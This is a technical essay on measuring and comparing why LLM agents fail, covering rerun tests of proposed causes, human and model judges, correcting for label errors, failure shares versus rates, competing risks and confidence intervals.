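*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2025) automates the test for multi-agent systems. A language model divides a failed run into attempts, each starting with a new plan, and proposes a faulty step in each. It then rewrites the plan or an instruction at that step, and the system continues from there with everything earlier unchanged. With these corrections, 18% of the failed runs succeeded on one set of web tasks, 28% on another, and 49% on a set of mathematics problems in a different framework. On the web tasks, the reruns confirmed or refuted 30–60% of the proposed causes. The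 rest remained unresolved, presumably in part because a rerun can't test a proposed cause if the agent ignores the correction.

Ma and colleagues also found that several corrections could each rescue the same run, as with steps 4 and 6 of the parcel run. Choosing the earliest correction is a convention, and a developer may reasonably prefer to fix the later step if that is easier.

A single rerun is hard to interpret because language models usually produce somewhat different text each time, so a run may succeed after a correction by luck. A fair test of step 4 therefore compares reruns with and without the correction. Suppose the agent succeeds nine times out of ten when it continues from the corrected step, and three times out of ten when it continues from the original, wrong step, because it sometimes uses the calculator anyway. The difference between nine and three is the evidence for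 step 4. This test takes 20 partial reruns. Testing all three errors takes 60, and doing the same for 100 similar runs takes 6,000.

The software also has to restore the environment. In the coat run, an experimenter could edit the record so that the agent appears to have chosen the wool coat. But if the shop's database still lists a large raincoat, the run will fail whatever the agent does next.

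A run restored from a saved state may not match the original. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, and continued each one with a fixed program instead of a language model. The restored copies always behaved like one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files did not include the position of the random-number generator, and restoring it removed every difference. The final scores were the same throughout, so it is unclear how often such differences would change a conclusion about an agent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend measuring how closely a restored run matches an unedited one before interpreting any correction.

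Many methods ask a language model to predict the result of a rerun instead of doing one. *DeFA* does this, as does *FALAT* (Rafi and Kim, 2026), which judges whether correcting a step would have been enough to recover the expected result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that someone who only reads a finished trace can't distinguish a cause from something that merely occurred alongside the failure. This is a good objection to claims about causes, but a study that reports only how many failed runs contain an unchecked answer doesn't need reruns, as long as it doesn't claim that the missing check caused the failures.

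Researchers can also produce failed runs with a known cause by planting an error in a successful run. *Who&When Pro*, a larger successor to Who&When, replays a successful run up to a chosen point and then inserts a mistake. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the data, *Who&When Pro* keeps only the mistakes that make the run fail. It contains 12,326 failed runs with 18 kinds of error.

Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, though. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) planted faults in traces of coding agents and found that a simple rule could detect them perfectly from a mark left by the editing. The paper did not count results on those faults as evidence.

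### Programs, people and model judges

A program gives the same run the same label every time, and it can check the steps of a run as well as how it ended. In the parcel run, it could detect that the agent never called the calculator. It can't detect that $18 is the price for Sweden unless someone has supplied the right price or written a rule for that case.

Some methods have a language model write the rules. The survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes one such method, *AgentRx*. A language model lists conditions that a correct run should satisfy, such as "look up an order before changing it". The system checks every step against these conditions and gives the results to a model judge, which then has much less raw text to reason about.

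People can apply categories that require understanding the task, but they are slow and sometimes disagree. The four annotators for TRAIL needed 30 to 40 minutes per trace, so reading all 148 traces once would take 74 to 99 hours. According to Ma and colleagues, the annotators of Who&When initially disagreed on about 20% of cases and settled the differences by discussion. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of those cases and considered the label uncertain in 14, some for more than one reason. In nine of the 14, the agents had made several separate attempts, each of which could have its own decisive error. In five, two agents shared the blame, and in seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step.

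*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that such disagreement is often legitimate. Three experts independently marked every faulty step in 289 runs, and they differed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first and count anything else as an error, while another accepts an agent that starts by writing code. The researchers therefore keep all the answers and rank each step by how many experts chose it.

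People seem to agree much more on the broad category of a failure than on the exact step where the run went wrong. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators judged failed software tasks with a taxonomy that separates the agent's mistakes from defects in the task itself, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.929.

Model judges are now common because they can read thousands of traces. *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced a scaffold for coding agents, is an early example. GPT-4o read 248 runs in which an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had failed to fix a software problem, and put each into one of nine categories that the researchers had defined. Its labels matched the researchers' labels on 87% of a hand-labelled sample. It classified 52.0% of the failures as wrong or overly specific solutions and 23.4% as chains of failed edits.

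If the 87% agreement holds for all 248 runs, about 32 labels differ from what the researchers would have chosen. The overall rate doesn't show which categories those labels involve. If many involve failed edits, that category's share could be badly wrong, because it contains only about 58 runs. The differences matter little if they are spread evenly across categories.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), a harder test of coding agents, had GPT-5 write a paragraph of reasoning about each failed run and then choose one failure mode. It cites the 87% from *SWE-agent* to support this method. But that figure is for a different judge, which applied other categories to other tasks, so it is weak evidence of how accurate GPT-5's labels are.

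### How accurate are current judges?

TRAIL tests whether a judge can find every error in a trace and name its category. The traces come from a group of agents answering research questions and from a single agent fixing software. Deshpande and colleagues added restrictions on the coding agent, such as limits on output length, to bring out more errors. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best judge in 2025.

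Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*. In the table below, "category" is an F1 score, which combines the share of reported labels that are right with the share of true labels that the judge finds. "Joint" is the share of reported errors with both the place and the category right.

| Judge | Research: category | Research: joint | Software: category | Software: joint |
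|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 0.389 | 18.3% | 0.148 | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.238 | 8.7% | 0.330 | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.352 | 10.6% | 0.410 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace | 0.434 | 14.6% | 0.504 | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4, step by step | 0.547 | 61.6% | 0.698 | 63.8% |

The newer models were hardly better than older ones at locating errors when they read a whole trace at once, although GPT-5.4 was better at naming the categories. The software traces average more than 600,000 tokens, and 23–29% of them were too long for the newer models to read. GPT-5.4 did far better when it assessed each step separately and a second stage combined the results. Madvil and colleagues, who work for Deepchecks, were testing their own framework, and the joint score doesn't penalise a judge for missed errors. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that the procedure matters more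 than the choice of model.

Accuracy also varies widely between categories. In the 2025 test, almost every judge scored zero on identifying failures to keep track of earlier information. On identifying agents that drifted from their goal, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.70 and OpenAI's o3 scored 0.24. These two judges would probably produce quite different failure profiles from the same traces.

Who&When tests whether models can find the single decisive step in a failed run, which sounds easier. It contains 184 failed runs. In 126 of them, a program assembled the team of agents, and the traces are about nine steps long. The other 58 come from hand-built systems and average 29 steps. Models from 2025 generally found the right step less than 10% of the time.

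Models from 2026 do much better, but still miss the decisive step in about half of short traces and most long ones. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models found the decisive step in 43–52% of the short traces and 25–39% of the long ones. The long-trace percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 traces, in which 25% and 39% would be four traces apart, too small a difference to rank the models. In *CatchBench*, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50% on the 126 short runs, where random guessing gets 12%.

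Some of the remaining errors may be due to the labels. Ma and colleagues found that GPT-5 identified the labelled step in 53% of the 15 cases they considered clear, and in 7% of the 14 uncertain ones. In and colleagues go further, attributing the poor results of earlier tests mainly to the assumption that only one step can be the correct answer. Ma and colleagues' 29 cases are too few to show how much of the shortfall the labels explain, but a perfect score on Who&When may not be possible or even desirable.

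A judge's answers may also leave out information that is present in its internal activity. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small Qwen model as it read the short traces. The classifier found the right step 47.6% of the time, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. Unlike the model, the classifier was trained on labelled examples, so part of its advantage may come from regularities in the dataset.

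Results on other tests are similar. *TrajAudit* (2026), a method for diagnosing coding agents, found the exact failing step in 40–56% of traces, depending on which of five models it used, and came within three steps in 62–71%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the five at finding the step, but 45.9% of its explanations were right, a smaller share than for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-5.4 identified the first error in 24% of the easier traces and 7% of the harder ones. Its F1 score for finding all the errors fell much less, from 0.40 on the easier traces to 0.34 on the harder ones, so a judge's reliability also depends on whether it has to find the first error or all of them.

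Judges come closest to human reliability when the question is broad and the evidence is good. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, the best judge could run the code and tests, and its agreement with the human labels reached a kappa of 0.833. Weaker judges tended to err in the same way, by labeling failures as the task's fault when the agent had caused them.

### How label errors distort a comparison

Sensitivity and specificity describe a judge's errors in a category. Sensitivity is the share of runs with the failure that the judge labels as having it, and specificity is the share of runs without the failure that the judge leaves unlabelled.

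Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 labels 700 runs, 100 of which contain an unchecked answer. It correctly flags 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 60 (10%) of the other 600. It therefore reports 140 cases, or 20% of runs, when the true figure is about 14%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction by running this calculation backwards:

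true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, the formula gives (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978.

Without the correction, even a judge that treats two models identically makes them look more alike than they are. If the true failure rates are 10% and 30%, this judge will report 17% and 31%, so a threefold difference looks less than twofold. The correction recovers the true rates as long as the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both models.

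That condition can easily fail. Suppose two models both leave answers unchecked in 20% of runs. Model A writes short traces, and the judge has its usual sensitivity of 0.8. Model B writes long ones, in which the judge finds only half the cases. Specificity is 0.9 for both:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| True rate | 20% | 20% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Observed rate | 24% | 18% |
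| Rate corrected with model A's figures | 20% | 11% |

The correction has made the false difference larger. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states that reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes the judge behaves the same way on all of them. The evidence on trace length gives reason to doubt that assumption. On TRAIL, judges did worse on longer inputs by every measure, and on Who&When all five recent models did worse on the long traces.

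Hidden reasoning could have a similar effect. Some developers let researchers read a model's full reasoning, while others provide only a summary or nothing. If an agent writes "I should use the calculator, but I'll skip it", a judge that sees this sentence can easily label the missing check. A judge that sees only the tool calls and the final message has to detect that the check is missing. A judge may also miss the same errors as the model it assesses, particularly if both come from the same developer.

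A judge that applies the same standards to two models can still have different error rates on them, because the number of false alarms depends on what other failures each model has. For example, a judge might make only one kind of error, labeling 30% of misread tool results as unchecked answers. If two models each leave 20 answers unchecked in 100 runs, but the first misreads 10 tool results in its other runs and the second misreads 40, the judge would report 23 unchecked answers for the first model and 32 for the second. When every run gets a single label, each mistake also removes a run from its correct category.

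The correction becomes unstable when a judge is poor. With a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.6, the formula divides by 0.1, which turns an error of one percentage point in the observed rate into an error of ten points in the result. Very low sensitivity is a problem even without false alarms. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle customers' transactions, found that its judge detected only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. A judge with a one-in-five chance of detecting each failure will miss every failure in about a third of samples that contain five, so a reported rate of zero from such a judge doesn't show that a model is free of the failure.

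### What a study needs to report

Readers can assess model-made labels only if they know the judge's exact version and prompt, the labelling rule, and what the judge could see. These details can matter. Ma and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the long Who&When traces from 6% to 24% just by numbering the steps and adding a short reminder of the annotators' instructions. In *CatchBench*, the judges saw at most 1,500 characters of each step. If some traces were too long for the judge to read, a study should report how many it left out for each model, since leaving out the longest runs can change the comparison.

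The study also needs human labels for a sample of each model's runs. The sample must include runs in which the judge found no failure, because otherwise there is no way to estimate how many failures it missed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using such a sample to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and reporting the corrected rate with a confidence interval.

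Another method, PPI++, starts from the failure rate in the human labels and uses the judge to refine it. In its simplest form, if people find a failure in 15% of a model's sample, and the judge finds it in 22% of the sample and 20% of the remaining runs, the estimate is 15 + (20 − 22) = 13%. Because people label a sample of each model's own runs, this method doesn't need to assume that the judge errs equally on every model.

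A study should also report agreement for each category, ideally as raw counts. Whether a judge tends to miss errors or raise false alarms matters too. *CodeTracer* compared judges whose F1 scores for finding faulty steps were all between 46% and 48%. GPT-5 stopped searching earlier and missed some steps that contributed to a failure, while Claude Sonnet 4 found more of them but raised more false alarms. Switching from one judge to the other could change the number of errors a study reports, even if the agents stayed the same.

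Checking the judge on rare categories takes a lot of work. If a sample contains ten true cases and the judge finds eight, its estimated sensitivity is 0.8, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.97. If the judge assigns the category to 20% of runs and its specificity is exactly 0.9, the corrected rate could be anywhere from 11% to 29%. Finding even ten cases of a failure that occurs in 5% of runs would take a random sample of about 200 runs. Reading them at the pace of TRAIL's annotators would take at least 100 hours for each model, so most studies can probably validate only their broader categories.

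## How can failure counts be made comparable between models?

Suppose every failed run is labeled correctly, and 30 of one model's runs and 24 of another's failed at checking the answer. These counts alone don't show which model is better at checking. A researcher can divide each count by the number of the model's runs that failed, by its total number of runs, or by the number that reached the check. These three rates can rank the models differently.

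### Share, rate and stage failure rate

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Failure share | failures in the category / all failed runs | When the model fails, how often does it fail this way? |
| Failure rate | failures in the category / all runs | How often will a user meet this failure? |
| Stage failure rate | failures at the stage / runs that reached the stage | How often does the model fail here once it gets this far? |

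In an invented test, a small and a large model each attempt the same 200 tasks once. Every task has three stages: the agent collects information with tools, plans a change, and verifies the result. A run stops at the first stage it fails. The small model fails 60 runs at tool use, 30 at planning and 30 at verification. The large one fails 4, 12 and 24. For verification, the measures come out as follows:

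| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Failed runs | 120 | 40 |
| Runs that reached verification | 110 | 184 |
| Failure share | 30/120 = 25% | 24/40 = 60% |
| Failure rate | 30/200 = 15% | 24/200 = 12% |
| Stage failure rate | 30/110 = 27% | 24/184 = 13% |

The large model fails at verification less often than the small model, both over all tasks and among the runs that reach verification. But verification makes up a larger share of the large model's failures, so the shares alone could make it look worse at this step.

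If the large model failed 36 runs at verification instead of 24, its failure rate would rise to 18%, above the small model's 15%, but its stage failure rate would be about 20%, still below the small model's 27%. Users would see more verification failures from the large model, even though it is more likely to pass verification when it reaches that stage. A company deciding how many answers its staff should review needs the failure rate, while a researcher asking whether the larger model is better at checking needs the stage failure rate.

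Multiplying the stage pass rates also gives the overall score. The small model passes 70% of its tool-use stages, 79% of its planning stages and 73% of its verification stages, which gives 40%, or 80 successes in 200. *I2O2I-Nav* (2026), a test of agents that find their way from one building into another, points out that this follows from counting alone, so the stages don't have to be independent. It recommends publishing the number of runs that reached each stage. If no run reached a stage, its failure rate is undefined, not zero.

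Readers can often convert published shares into rates, because a category's rate equals its share multiplied by the model's overall failure rate. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CODA-BENCH*, gave agents data-analysis tasks in which the relevant files were hidden among hundreds of others. In the same scaffold, GPT-5.5 failed 40.3% of the tasks and Kimi K2.6 failed 56.2%. The researchers classified a sample of the failures by hand, and multiplying their shares by these failure rates gives the last two columns:

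| Category | GPT-5.5 share | Kimi K2.6 share | GPT-5.5 rate | Kimi K2.6 rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Finding the data | 33.0% | 40.7% | 13.3% | 22.9% |
| Understanding the task | 16.5% | 12.0% | 6.6% | 6.7% |
| Writing the code | 44.0% | 34.7% | 17.7% | 19.5% |
| Running the code | 6.5% | 12.6% | 2.6% | 7.1% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that stronger models "shift more of their errors toward analytical reasoning and code formulation". That is true of each type's share of a model's errors, but GPT-5.5 didn't make more coding errors per task. The two models' coding error rates are too close to distinguish with a sample of about 200 failures. The clearer difference is that GPT-5.5 failed to find the data much less often.

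### Shares have to add up to 100%

One category's share of failures can rise only if another's falls. If a developer eliminated the small model's 60 tool-use failures and all those runs then succeeded, verification's share would rise from 25% to 50%, even though the model would fail at verification as often as before.

Statisticians call data of this kind compositional. According to Erb, Gloor and Quinn (2020), in *Compositional data analysis and related methods applied to genomics*, John Aitchison laid out the theory in the 1980s with geology in mind, where researchers often describe a rock by each component's percentage of its mass. He analysed the ratios between components, usually as logarithms so that a doubling and a halving have the same size. In the invented test, the ratio of verification failures to planning failures is 1 for the small model and 2 for the large one. This ratio stays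 the same however many tool-use failures there are. Both kinds of failure are rarer in absolute terms for the large model, but the ratio doesn't show this.

Log-ratios are undefined when a category is empty, and 40 failures spread over 14 categories usually leave some empty. Coenders et al. repeat Aitchison's advice to consider why a zero occurred. The scaffold may prevent a model from failing in that way, or the sample may be too small to include a case.

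The requirement that failure shares sum to one also distorts correlations across models. If three shares have equal variance across models, their average pairwise correlation must be −0.5. So if models with a lower share of tool-use failures have a higher share of verification failures, this requirement alone may explain the pattern.

Failure rates are less constrained than shares because a run that no longer fails in one category can become a success. Researchers who know how many runs each model made can avoid most of the problem by using rates. Reporting the number of failures beside the shares also helps. *Hell or High Water* (2025), a test of how agents recover when tools break, does this for three models with 489, 511 and 496 failures. These totals are so similar that the shares can almost stand in for rates. Llama 3.3 failed to find the right tool about 329 times (66.3% of its failures)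 and GPT-4o about 269 times (52.6%), so the counts and shares show a similar difference.

### Early failures hide later ones

The small model had only 110 chances to fail at verification, because 90 of its runs had already failed. Medical statisticians call this problem competing risks. A patient who dies of a heart attack can't die of cancer later, so better heart treatment can raise the number of cancer deaths without cancer becoming more dangerous. *Estimation of the adjusted cause‐specific cumulative probability using flexible regression models* explains that the probability of dying from one cause depends on the hazards of all the causes, where a hazard is the rate of an event among those still at risk of it. In a test of agents, the stage failure rate corresponds to the hazard, and the failure rate corresponds to the probability of dying from one cause.

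*ClinLens* shows how much an early stage can hide. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ClinLens*, asked agents to analyse hospital records and checked the results in a fixed order. The first failed check in 1,010 runs was distributed like this:

| Check | Runs that reached it | First failures |
|---|---:|---:|
| Required files present and readable | 1,010 | 78 |
| Right patient | 932 | 33 |
| Right hospital episode | 899 | 840 |
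| Right time window, then valid analysis | 59 | 59 |

No run passed both the time window and the analysis checks, but together these account for under 6% of first failures, so they look like minor problems when only first failures are counted. Zhu and colleagues warn that early failures can mask later defects. Unlike the runs in the invented test, these runs continued after their first failure, and 5.4% reached the correct final answer despite having failed an earlier check. When runs continue like this, researchers can score every check separately as well as reporting the first failure.

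Estimating the effect of a repair requires a further assumption, such as that the repaired runs would fail at each remaining stage at the same rate as the other runs. Under that assumption, if a developer fixed all 60 of the small model's tool-use failures, about 43 of the 200 runs would fail at planning and 43 at verification. The repair would add only about 34 successes, and the share of all runs that fail at verification would rise from 15% to 21%.

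This assumes that the 60 runs would have gone as well as the 140 that passed tool use. They may not have, because tasks that need awkward tool calls may be harder in other ways. Without the assumption, anywhere from none to all of the 60 could fail at verification, so the verification failure rate could be from 15% to 45%. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* makes a similar point about medicine. Statisticians can estimate a hazard while competing events occur, but the estimate doesn't show what would happen if those events disappeared. A comment on that article, *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models*, recommends stating which of the two questions a study addresses.

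Researchers can test the assumption by giving an agent the correct result of an early stage. Zhang and colleagues did this on 119 of their harder tasks by telling the agent which files to use. Without this help, GPT-5.5 had found the right files in 63.2% of the tasks and answered 44.5% correctly. If all the correct answers came from runs with the right files, about 70% of those runs succeeded. When the agent received the file paths for every task, it succeeded on 68.9%. The tasks on which it had failed to find the files were apparently not much harder to finish than the others, though a sample of 119 is too small to rule out a difference of several points.

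Comparing stage failure rates between models also assumes that the tasks reaching each stage are similarly difficult. The small model's 110 verifications probably came from easier tasks than the large model's 184, so the comparison may make the small model look better than it is. At least 94 of the 200 tasks must have reached verification under both models, and comparing the models on only those tasks would remove the difference in which tasks are counted.

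### Agents that go back to earlier stages

Agents rarely pass through the stages once and in order. A coding agent may edit a file, run the tests, see them fail, revise its plan and edit again. If the second round of tests passes, the run has failed verification once and passed it once. A researcher can count only the stage at which a run finally failed, or count every visit to every stage. Both methods are reasonable, but they give different failure rates for each stage.

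Agents can also skip a stage. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that edits a file, skips the test, attempts a repair and gives up. If "reaching verification" means starting a check, this run never reached it, and a model that always skips its checks has no verification failures. A better definition would count every run that produced something to check as having reached verification. Software also has to record where stages begin and end. *Tracing the Messy Middle* notes that coding tools don't expose these boundaries by default, so each team has to add its own signals, and the results are not comparable between teams.

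Counting visits also has a problem, because some visits involve more work than others. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, divides the number of stages at which attempts failed by the number of stages that attempts reached. Stages of one type failed 36% of the time with one hand or gripper and 52% with two arms. The paper cautions that a rate per stage compares stages of different sizes.

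A single failure rate for each stage can also mislead because it combines first and later visits to that stage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that, in *SWE-agent*'s results, GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Part of the difference may reflect harder tasks, which produce more failed edits. Still, a model that returns to a stage more often will have a larger share of later visits, so it would be better to report failure rates for first and later visits separately.

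Researchers can also drop the stages and follow the runs step by step, calculating at each step the chance that an event occurs in the runs still going. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this method to study when agents end an episode. Runs still going at step 20 count as "censored", meaning the event had not happened when observation stopped. The method can handle loops, but step 10 may be near the end of one model's work and near the beginning of another's.

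### Runs, steps and labels

Dividing failures by the number of turns, to allow for models that work for longer, can reverse a comparison. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 took 18.1 turns per task on average and Kimi K2.6 took 39.4. Kimi therefore failed 1.4 tasks per 100 turns and GPT-5.5 failed 2.2, although Kimi failed more of the tasks. The scaffold can affect the rate even more. GPT-5.5 solved about 60% of the tasks with OpenAI's Codex CLI and 61% with Mini-SWE-agent, but took 6.8 turns per task with the first and 32.5 with the second. Per turn, the same model would appear to fail almost five times as often with Codex.

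A rate per tool call is useful for errors that belong to a single call, such as malformed arguments. Suppose model A makes 4 calls per run and gets 2% of them wrong, while model B makes 20 and gets 1% wrong. Model B is better at writing calls, but if the errors are independent, 18% of its runs contain at least one bad call, compared with 8% of model A's. A developer choosing a model needs both the per-call and per-run rates, as well as the number of bad calls that led to a failed run.

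When a run can have several labels, a failure category's percentage can be calculated from the number of runs or the number of labels. *UniACE* divides the number of labels in a category by the total number of labels for that model, so its percentages add up to 100. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* divides by runs, and its two most common patterns appear in 82.5% and 78.1% of 800 runs. Dividing by labels can mislead when one model receives more labels per run than another. If two models each omit a check in 40 of 100 failed runs, but the first has 100 labels in total and the second has 200, the missing check will account for 40% of the first model's labels and 20% of the second's.

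Assigning each failure to a single category doesn't make counts comparable, because the counts can depend on the order in which the categories are tested. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) applied a taxonomy of reasoning failures to 12 models, and about half the failures fitted more than one category. A judge tested the categories in a fixed order and assigned one label to each failure. Changing the order shifted the share of the initially most common category by about fifty percentage points, and swapping two tests changed the most common category for 11 of the 12 models. A study that uses single labels needs to apply the same order to every model and show how the results change under a different order.

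### Stronger models fail on harder tasks

Even if two models attempt the same tasks, they fail on different ones. A stronger model solves most of the easy tasks, so its failures come mainly from the hard ones. Its failure profile can therefore differ from a weaker model's even if both models fail in the same way on any given kind of task.

Here is an invented example with 120 easy tasks and 80 hard ones. Suppose that verification causes a quarter of all failures on easy tasks and three quarters on hard tasks, for both models:

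| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Failures on easy tasks | 60 | 4 |
| of which verification | 15 | 1 |
| Failures on hard tasks | 60 | 36 |
| of which verification | 45 | 27 |
| Verification's share of all failures | 60/120 = 50% | 28/40 = 70% |

The whole difference between 50% and 70% comes from the mix of tasks. A breakdown by difficulty would show that the models have identical shares within each group.

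The results from *CODA-BENCH* show the same shift on a smaller scale. The 119 harder tasks make up 12% of the benchmark. Based on the published scores, they account for about 13% of Kimi K2.6's failures and 16% of GPT-5.5's. However, *LiveUIBench* (2026), which tested 17 models on 500 tasks, found that a higher-scoring model can fail tasks that a lower-scoring one completes.

Researchers can remove much of this effect by comparing only the tasks that both models fail. This shows how the models fail on tasks that neither can complete, but it discards every task that only the small model fails. In the 200-task test, at most 40 tasks would remain, and at least 80 of the small model's 120 failures would drop out. A study of what size improves needs those discarded failures, because they are the ones the larger model avoids. A sensible study would report rates over all tasks first and then the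 comparison on shared failures.

Sampling rules can also implicitly select tasks by difficulty. *OmniStepBench* (2026) chose 30 tasks and examined all the models' failed runs on them, so the tasks were the same for every model, but better models still contributed fewer runs. *Claw-Eval* (2026) assigned a failure mode only when a model failed a task in all three trials. Claude Opus 4.8 failed 8.7% of the tasks in that test's general group all three times, but failed 24.8% at least once. Under this rule, about two thirds of the tasks it failed at least once would be missing from its failure profile. The rule records only consistent failures, but someone who runs an agent once per customer also encounters occasional ones.

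### Equal limits on steps and tokens

A limit on steps or tokens can cause some failures and hide others. *WorldBench* (2026) assigns each failed run one of five failure modes, and up to 43% of failures for the small model EuroLLM-9B were runs that hit the iteration cap. If those runs had continued, some would presumably have ended in a wrong answer or a damaging edit, and others might have succeeded.

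Giving two models the same limit can make their failure counts more comparable, but the choice of limit matters because an agent that takes fewer steps can use more tokens. In *CODA-BENCH*, GPT-5.5 used about 381,000 tokens in 6.8 turns with Codex, and 101,000 tokens in 32.5 turns with Mini-SWE-agent. A cap of 20 turns would mostly affect the Mini-SWE-agent runs, while a cap of 200,000 tokens would mostly affect the Codex runs. Cost can also rank models differently from token use. With the OpenHands scaffold, Kimi K2.6 used about two and a half times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 but cost an estimated $0.41 per task, compared with $0.65 for GPT-5.5.

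It is usually best to set the limits high enough that runs rarely reach them, and to report how many runs of each model did. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), which added hazards such as faulty tools to agents' surroundings, found that fewer than 1% of runs reached its limit of 70 steps, so the limit explains almost none of the extra failures that the hazards caused. If many runs reach a limit, researchers can rerun those tasks with the limit doubled and see which failures remain.

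A mismatch in the setup can be harder to spot. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a test of how well models detect money laundering, gives its failure rates as percentages of all cases. Qwen3.5-27B raised false alarms in 38.7% of cases and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B in 63.3%. But the service rejected another 38.7% of the smaller model's requests because of a mismatch in the context budget, and those requests produced no output that could count as a false alarm. Among the cases each model answered, the false alarm rates were nearly equal, at 63% for the smaller model and 64% for the larger.

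### How precise is a count?

Small numbers of failures leave a lot of uncertainty. In the 200-task test, tool use accounts for 4 of the large model's 40 failures, or 10%. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. For proportions, a good choice is the Wilson interval, which *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) writes as:

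(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed proportion, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. With p = 0.10 and n = 40, the interval runs from about 4% to 23%. If the category were empty, the interval would run from 0 to about 9%, so a type of failure that doesn't appear in a sample of 40 could still account for one in twelve of the model's failures.

The textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives an interval of zero width for an empty category, as if the researcher were certain that the true rate is zero. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in simulations that these intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) is more accepting of the textbook formula,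 but for evaluations with many questions. Failure categories often contain only a few cases, so the advice from Bowyer and colleagues seems more relevant.

Intervals for the differences between the two models change how the 200-task test looks. These are approximate and treat the two models' results as independent:

| Verification measure | Small | Large | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
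| Failure share | 25% | 60% | +35 points (+18 to +52) |
| Failure rate | 15% | 12% | −3 points (−10 to +4) |
| Stage failure rate | 27% | 13% | −14 points (−24 to −5) |

The fall in the failure rate could easily be due to chance, but the fall in the stage failure rate probably isn't. If there were 36 verification failures instead of 24, the failure rate would rise and the stage failure rate would still fall, but either change could be due to chance.

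When two models attempt the same tasks, a researcher can often get a narrower confidence interval by taking the difference between their results on each task. Miller recommends this whenever possible. If the two models' results vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference halves and the interval shrinks by about 30%. The gain is probably smaller for rare failures, which two models seldom make on the same task.

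Comparing models on more failure categories makes a false positive more likely. If two models are identical and a study tests 14 independent categories at the 5% level, it has about a 51% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. Standard confidence intervals also don't account for labeling errors, which need a separate correction.

### Repeated runs are not new tasks

On many tasks, an agent succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero didn't remove the variation. One agent succeeded on 34.4% of single attempts, but it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts and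 only 15.5% all five times. For over a third of the tasks, whether a single run fails is therefore partly luck. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes about 54% of the variance in its agents' scores to differences between repeated runs.

Repeating each task reduces this noise, but five runs of one task provide less information than single runs of five tasks. Suppose an agent attempts 40 tasks five times each, and makes a certain failure every time on four of them and never on the rest. That gives 20 failures in 200 runs, or 10%, with a Wilson interval of 7% to 15%. But the repetitions added no information here, so the interval should be based on 4 failures in 40 tasks, which gives 4% to 23%.

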